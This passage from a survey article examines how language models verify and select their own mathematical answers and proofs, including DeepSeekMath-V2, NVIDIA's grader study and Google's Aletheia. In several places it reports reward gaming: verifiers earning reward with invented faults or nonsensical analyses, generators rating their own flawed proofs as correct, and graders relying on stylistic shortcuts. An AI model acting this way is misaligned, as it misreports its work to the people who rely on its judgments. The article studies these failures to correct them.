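That finding is compatible with the failures of self-correction, because a model's estimates of whether its answers are right are better suited to ranking several answers than to rewriting one. Suppose a model typically gives its right answers an 80% chance of being true and its wrong ones 60%. Picking the candidate with the highest estimate will then help. But if the model has only one answer, with an estimate of 60%, it should keep that answer unless it can find another that is more than 60% likely to be right. A low estimate also does not show where the mistake is.

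### When checking is easier than answering

The common argument for self-checking is that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested when this is true. They drew 128 responses per question from models that had not yet been instruction-trained, had the same model judge each response, and kept those it rated highly. They then measured how much more accurate the kept responses were than the full set. They call this gain the generation-verification gap, which is different from the gap defined earlier, a measure of what selection still misses.

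On mathematics, the smallest models gained little or nothing with most methods of judging. For larger models, Song and colleagues divided the gain by the room left for improvement, since a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point. When the judgments included written reasoning, this relative gain rose steadily with the computation used to train the model. A stronger judge also produced a larger gain from the same responses, while a stronger generator's responses were harder to judge, probably because its mistakes were subtler. Different methods caught different mistakes. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, three methods each gained 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the responses that passed all three gained 3.7.

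A task can be easy to check in principle but too hard for a particular model to check, perhaps because the model saw few examples of such checking in training. Solving a Sudoku puzzle takes search, while checking a solution only requires looking at each row, column and box. Yet on four-by-four puzzles, Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their own answers. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the solutions it kept after checking were correct.

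On trivia questions, no Qwen2 model gained as much as one point from checking its own answers. Song and colleagues argue that a model either learned the fact or did not, so asking it again adds little.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) complicates that explanation. Models trained on invented facts in the study could recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to answer collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. Newer commercial models showed a similar pattern with real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

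If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers this well, keeping only those it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the researchers supplied the scores it judged, and a model would probably reject fewer of its own wrong answers, because those are the ones it finds most plausible. Both studies could therefore be right, since models can recognise some facts they cannot recall, but this ability may help little when they filter their own answers.

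Recognition also fails when facts change. After the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as true. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had similar trouble with weekly music charts, where they were less likely to reject a song from a neighbouring week than a random one from the top ten. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve GPT 5.4's or Gemini 3's answers or their overall ability to check statements. It made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

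### Checking two hundred candidates

Self-checking can work much better when it is used to choose among candidate answers. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each question and check each solution 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors and gave a verdict. The solution's score was the share of favourable verdicts. If the top three solutions scored within 5% of each other and disagreed on the answer, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the method returned the solution that won the most pairings.

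| Questions answered correctly | One answer | Vote of 200 | Self-check, no comparison | Self-check with comparison | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 | 495 |
| AIME 2024, second exam (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 | 137 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the seven extra MATH problems are weak evidence. The 22 extra reasoning questions are much stronger evidence. The checks used far more computation than the vote, but more votes would not have closed the gap, since 1,000 did about as well as 200.

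Checking can identify a correct answer that a majority vote would miss. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. That solution passed 98% of its checks, compared with 76% for the highest-scoring wrong answer and 36% for the answer 1.

Comparing solutions helped because it showed the model where an error might be. In one logic puzzle about liars and truth-tellers, a wrong solution relied on a statement that Luna never made. Given only this solution, a model has to check every claim against a long list of clues. Given a correct solution as well, it can start where the two first disagree about Luna. The comparison thus supplies some of the information about where the error is that Tyen and colleagues had to provide. It cannot help if all the solutions share the same mistake.

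Among questions with at least one correct solution, selection also became more accurate as the number of candidates grew, whereas Brown and colleagues' selectors became less accurate on MATH. Zhao and colleagues think a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is well written and therefore easier to verify.

The full procedure would take about 130 million tokens per question and cost about $650. A quick first screening reduced the cost to about $200. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker reduced it to $12, but that version scored 456 on MATH, below the vote.

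Simply asking for a verdict worked far less well. Zhao and colleagues asked models to judge difficult solutions that other models had produced in their experiments. GPT-4o rejected only 31% of the wrong solutions and did worse than chance at picking the right solution from a pair. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, rejected 69% of the wrong solutions without rejecting any right ones, and it picked the right solution from a pair 84.5% of the time. The failures of 2023 may therefore not apply to reasoning models, although judging another model's solution is a different task from reviewing an answer the model has just given.

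### Training a model to check

Reasoning models often write "wait" and appear to check their work, but these checks do not necessarily affect the answer. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues cite analyses in which most such checks had little effect. They tested whether training a model to answer also teaches it to check, and vice versa.

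The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One version of each learned to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning with GRPO. The other also wrote solutions, but was rewarded only for correctly judging whether a solution was right. A program labelled the solutions by comparing them with reference answers, and the training used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that the model could not succeed by always giving the same verdict.

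| Model size | Verdicts correct before training | After training to answer | After training to check | Problems solved after training to answer | Problems solved after training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The verdicts in the table are on another model's solutions. Training models to answer did not reliably improve their verdicts. Models trained to check solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to answer, and their own solutions were shorter, by about three quarters for the largest model. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave better average results than training to answer alone, and the largest model trained this way solved 40.3% of problems.

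For that model, however, training to answer improved checking almost as much as training to check did. The difference may therefore shrink in larger models, which Chen and colleagues did not test. The gains in problem-solving also call for some caution, because the models are Qwen2.5, a family in which random rewards have raised mathematics scores. Random rewards are less likely to explain the smallest model's 17-point improvement in checking.

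The trained checker also improved voting slightly. Counting the smallest model's verdicts alongside its votes raised its score on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4%. Before the training, adding its verdicts changed that score by only 0.2 points and lowered the score on another benchmark by 3.6 points.

This model checks its answers without outside help when in use, but it learned this skill from reference answers. The self-training that Qi and colleagues studied differs because it used the model's own verdicts as labels.

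## A model trained to grade proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2

Researchers can use reference answers to train a model to check solutions that end in a number, but many proofs have no final answer to compare. Models trained only on final answers also tend to accept bad proofs, sometimes ones with obvious flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, published in November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a model to imitate experts' grades of proofs, then used it to train a model that writes proofs and grades its own work.

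### Teaching a model to grade

The team collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. A DeepSeek reasoning model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts graded a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap scored 0.

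The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any faults, and then gives one of the three scores. It learned through GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, with this reward:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If the expert scored a proof 0, the verifier received a reward of 1 for scoring it 0, 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and 0 for scoring it 1. It also received 0 if its response was in the wrong format.

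This reward ignores the written analysis. Suppose a proof fails because its sixth step divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that misses this error, reports a nonexistent one in the second step and gives the proof 0 still receives the full reward. Its analysis would mislead anyone who tried to repair the proof.

Experts therefore also graded some of the verifier's analyses on whether the faults they reported were real and justified the score. The team trained a second grader, called a meta-verifier, on these grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. In the example, the reward drops from 1 to 0 if the meta-verifier identifies the second step as sound and gives the analysis a score of 0.

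The average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned these quality scores, which the verifier had been trained to raise. Some of the increase could therefore be over-optimisation, which only new expert grades could rule out.

### Why reporting a flaw pays

The team next trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. The generator could improve a proof when given the verifier's criticism, but when it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Models prompted to review their own work often fail in a similar way.

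Shao and colleagues therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × A

P is the verifier's score for the proof. A measures the self-assessment and is the product of two terms, a quality score for the written analysis and 1 minus the difference between the generator's score and the verifier's.

Suppose the proof has a fatal gap, so P is 0. If the generator denies the gap and gives itself 1, the two scores differ by 1, A is 0, and the whole reward is 0. If it describes the gap correctly and gives itself 0, A is 1 and the reward is 0.24. The table shows other cases, assuming that every written analysis gets full marks for quality:

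| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Repairing the gap earns much more reward than reporting it, so the generator cannot do well by writing bad proofs and admitting that they are bad. The reward also discourages bluffing, because if a proof is either complete or fatally flawed, claiming that it is complete earns a higher expected reward only when the proof is more likely than not to be complete. But the generator maximizes its expected reward by giving the proof a score of 1 whether it is 55% or 99% sure, so the reward does not train it to express finer degrees of confidence.

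The reward compares the generator's self-assessment with the verifier's score, not an expert's, so the generator is rewarded for missing a flaw that the verifier also misses.

### From expert grades to automatic ones

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the verifier needs training on newly graded proofs to detect them. At first, experts graded these proofs with help from the verifier, which analysed each one several times to identify possible faults. Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, so the team then automated the grading.

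In the automatic version, the verifier analyses a proof many times. The meta-verifier then assesses each analysis that reports a fault several times, and a vote among these assessments decides whether the analysis is valid. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, it gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. Automatic grades replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that these grades agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figure.

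The finished model chooses among its own proofs without human labels, a separate reward model or tools. But it learned to do this from experts' grades of proofs and analyses, and from automatic grades produced by models trained on the experts' grades. So the system does not show that a model can learn to grade proofs without human grades.

The team says it aims to maintain a "generation-verification gap", meaning that the model should stay better at checking proofs than at writing them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the same term for what a selector misses, so they try to shrink the gap.

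### Choosing among its own proofs

The model made 32 separate attempts at each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In each attempt, it wrote a proof, assessed it and revised it up to seven times, stopping early if it gave the proof a perfect score. For each problem, the researchers then selected the proof that the model had scored highest. The selected proofs scored much higher than the average attempt.

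In this test, the verifier graded each proof by a majority vote over 32 analyses. Since the generator had been trained to predict the verifier's scores, the result shows that their scores match, but not that a mathematician would grade the proofs the same way.

For the hardest contest problems, the team used a much larger search, with one model writing and checking all the proofs:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times, which takes 4,096 analyses.
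2. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults.
3. The model writes a revised proof from each pair, which adds 512 proofs to the pool.
4. The system repeats the selection and revision until a proof passes all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

Requiring a proof to pass 64 checks is strict only for flaws that the model sometimes notices. If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, the proof has about a 0.1% chance of passing all 64. If the chance per check is 1%, the proof passes 53% of the time, and a proof whose only flaw is one the model never notices always passes. Searching through thousands of proofs also makes it more likely that a proof with such a flaw turns up.

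It is therefore important who graded the results:

| Test | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematical experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Mathematical experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points, 11 of 12 solved completely | Mathematical experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | DeepSeek's experts; the benchmark's creators supplied the other models' scores |
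| 91 in-house problems, one attempt | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek's own verifier |

The highest human score on that Putnam was 90. For every contest problem the model solved completely, it had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its own work. These results are the best evidence that the grading works, because people judged the proofs, but the three contests have only 24 problems. The problems were also public before the model's release, so it may have seen some solutions in training.

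Such results may not require a trained grader. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that another system also solved five of the six IMO problems by having existing models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, check and revise their proofs.

### Noise and shortcuts in the grades

A study led by NVIDIA in the same month gives reasons to be cautious about trained graders. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) first examined the human grades in the Open Proof Corpus, collected by Dekoninck and colleagues. They put the accuracy of these grades at 90.4%, but that figure is the rate at which two judges agreed, so a single judge is probably more accurate. The grades are still too noisy to rank the best graders, since a vote of eight judgments by gpt-oss-120b already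 matches 87.7% of them.

A grader can also score well on this corpus without checking the proofs' reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", accepts it if the text contains a row of three dashes, and rejects everything else. This rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use dashes to separate sections. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the text was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.

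The researchers therefore added a test without these shortcuts. It contains equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each of 19 hard problems with known final answers, so a judge that accepted solutions at random would be right about half the time. They then trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on about 3,000 proofs from the corpus, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human grade.

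| Judge | Accepted contest proofs that were correct | Correct contest proofs accepted | Accepted solutions with the right final answer | Solutions with the right final answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | Nearly 100% | 60% | 67% |
| After training | 54% | 95% | 63% | 17% |
| Stricter prompt, no training | 58% | 87% | 65% | 16% |

On contest proofs, training more than doubled the share of accepted proofs that were correct. On the balanced test, the trained judge accepted far fewer solutions, but those it accepted were hardly more likely to be correct. A stricter prompt had a similar effect without training. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the model mainly learned to notice missing justifications and apply a stricter standard, not to follow the mathematics better.

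This result may not apply to DeepSeek's verifier, because the NVIDIA study used far fewer training problems and its reward did not depend on the reasons given for a verdict, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier penalises invented faults. But Shao and colleagues report no balanced test of this kind, so they have not ruled out the same problem.

### More labels with less human work

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Peking University tried to get more varied training data without having experts grade every proof. They had three language models judge each proof a total of five times and kept it only if all five verdicts agreed. They grouped proofs that shared a problem source, a prompting method and the model that wrote them. People checked a sample from each group, and the team discarded the whole group if the human and model verdicts differed too often.

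Eighteen of the 30 slices passed, with average agreement of 94.3%. The final training set had 20,904 examples. The checks took less than 100 hours, while grading everything by hand would have taken at least 1,200.

Requiring five identical verdicts makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes proofs that are hard for models to judge. The training set also includes 3,688 official solutions, all labelled correct, and 1,489 deliberately bad answers such as refusals. A model could therefore learn to recognise the style of an official solution, much as the rule about dashes identified OpenAI's models.

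Training produced other shortcuts. The reward depended only on the final verdict, so a verifier could earn it by guessing, even if its analysis was repetitive or nonsensical. Yang and colleagues found that rewarding such text could ruin the model within 5 to 10 training steps. They added another language model that withheld the reward if the writing was clearly abnormal. In one sample, this happened for about 1% to 2% of outputs. They also changed how the length of an analysis affected training, because the standard method encouraged short analyses that accepted the proof.

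The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, judged 82.4% of 238 human-graded proofs correctly, up from 72.5% before training. The version with 8 billion parameters reached 76.8%, but it rejected only about 57% of the flawed proofs. Its accuracy fell to 58% when the researchers rewrote the proofs in the style of an online forum.

### Judging proofs one at a time or in tournaments

A selector that can tell which of two proofs is better does not need to grade each one accurately. In earlier work, Dekoninck and colleagues got better results by comparing proofs in pairs, but *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* got better results by grading each proof separately on a seven-point scale.

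Mahdavi and colleagues repeated both methods with two models on the data from both studies and found that the better method depended on the dataset and the model. One of the datasets has only 29 problems, so a single problem changes the score by more than three percentage points. The seven-point scale helped to select higher-scoring proofs, but it was not consistently better at finding a fully correct one.

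The number of model calls can therefore determine which method to use. Judging proofs separately takes the same number of calls for each proof, while comparing every pair takes a number of calls that grows with the square of the number of proofs. A knockout tournament needs only one comparison for each proof it eliminates, but one wrong comparison can eliminate the best proof. Mahdavi and colleagues use a knockout to reduce the pool, then judge each remaining proof many times.

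| Method | Calls for 16 proofs | Calls for 256 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each proof 32 times | 512 | 8,192 |
| Compare every pair | 120 | 32,640 |
| Knockout only | 15 | 255 |
| Knockout to 16, then 32 judgments each | – | 752 |

On problems with final answers, the combined method clearly beat a majority vote and did at least as well as a tournament alone. The evidence for proofs is much more limited. On one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gpt-oss-120b could barely solve, the combined method selected a correct proof half the time, while a simpler tournament never did.

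Any selection method can pick a wrong proof if the judge accepts wrong proofs. On two harder problems from the same contest, gpt-oss-120b wrote 48 proofs, all wrong, and GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Taking a majority vote over five judgments did not help, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution. Wrongly accepted proofs, like wrong programs that pass weak software tests, do the most harm when few candidates are correct.

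### Rejecting a proof after one objection

Majority voting works poorly here because most checks may miss a subtle flaw. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding it. A majority of five checks will find the flaw only 16% of the time, but at least one will find it 83% of the time. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore reject a proof as soon as any check reports an error.

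More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects a correct proof 5% of the time, at least one of five independent checks will reject it 23% of the time. DeepSeek's automatic grading reduces this risk by counting a reported fault only if other assessments confirm it.

Huang and colleagues instead try to make each check more thorough. Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. With GPT-5-mini, it raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from about 66% to 82% but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 85%.

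Some of those apparent false alarms were real errors that the human graders had missed. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected although the benchmark labelled them correct. Nine had critical errors, nine had minor ones, and the objections to the other two were unfounded. The smaller Qwen3-30B's objections were unfounded in 18 of 20 cases. Rejecting a proof after one objection therefore makes sense only if the checker is strong enough to make reliable objections.

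The team also used these checks to help Gemini 3 Pro revise its proofs for IMO 2025, and people graded the proofs out of 42 points. The model scored 13 without checks, 17 with 12 repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the progressive method, which used fewer tokens than the repeated checks. Most of the five-point difference between the two methods came from one problem, so it is weak evidence that the progressive method is better. All three scores are far below the roughly 35 points that DeepSeek's search earned, but that search is much larger, and Huang and colleagues estimate that such a search takes at least thousands of calls per problem.

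A system can save some of this work if an exact test is available. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a system that makes conjectures about simple abstract computers and discards any that fail to predict every recorded step. A language model writes and grades informal proofs only for conjectures that pass this test, using the same three-level scale as DeepSeek.

### What Google discloses about Deep Think and Aletheia

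Google DeepMind has published strong results from similar systems but much less about how those systems choose among candidate solutions. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. The company also says it trained the model on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions and general hints.

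That account does not explain how the model scores or combines the solutions, which could involve a learned grader, a comparison between solutions or something else. The result is well supported, because IMO coordinators graded the 2025 proofs by the same criteria as students' proofs and awarded 35 of 42 points. But they reviewed only the proofs, not the system that produced them.

Google says more about Aletheia, a research agent built on Deep Think. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes a generator, a verifier and a reviser. The generator proposes a solution, and the verifier assesses it in ordinary language. If the verifier finds the solution correct, the system returns it. If the solution needs minor fixes, the reviser makes them and the verifier checks it again. If it has a critical flaw, the generator starts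 over. These three outcomes resemble DeepSeek's three scores, but Google does not say whether it trained the verifier on expert grades. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, the same Deep Think model does all three jobs.

Aletheia can also report that it failed to solve a problem, which Luong and Mirrokni say saved researchers time. It solved four of 700 open Erdős problems without human help, and Google rates all four solutions below publishable quality.

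Human assessors also examined Aletheia's proofs in First Proof, a test of ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians released from their current research. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a majority of assessors accepted Aletheia's proofs of six lemmas, and experts judged about five of OpenAI's proofs correct. InfoQ (2026) reports that people at OpenAI helped choose the company's best attempts, while Aletheia ran without such help.

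Aletheia produced two versions of its proof for the seventh lemma, and one was invalid. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the error in the invalid version as fatal but very well hidden. GPT-5.4 had trouble showing precisely what was wrong, partly because it could find few counterexamples online.
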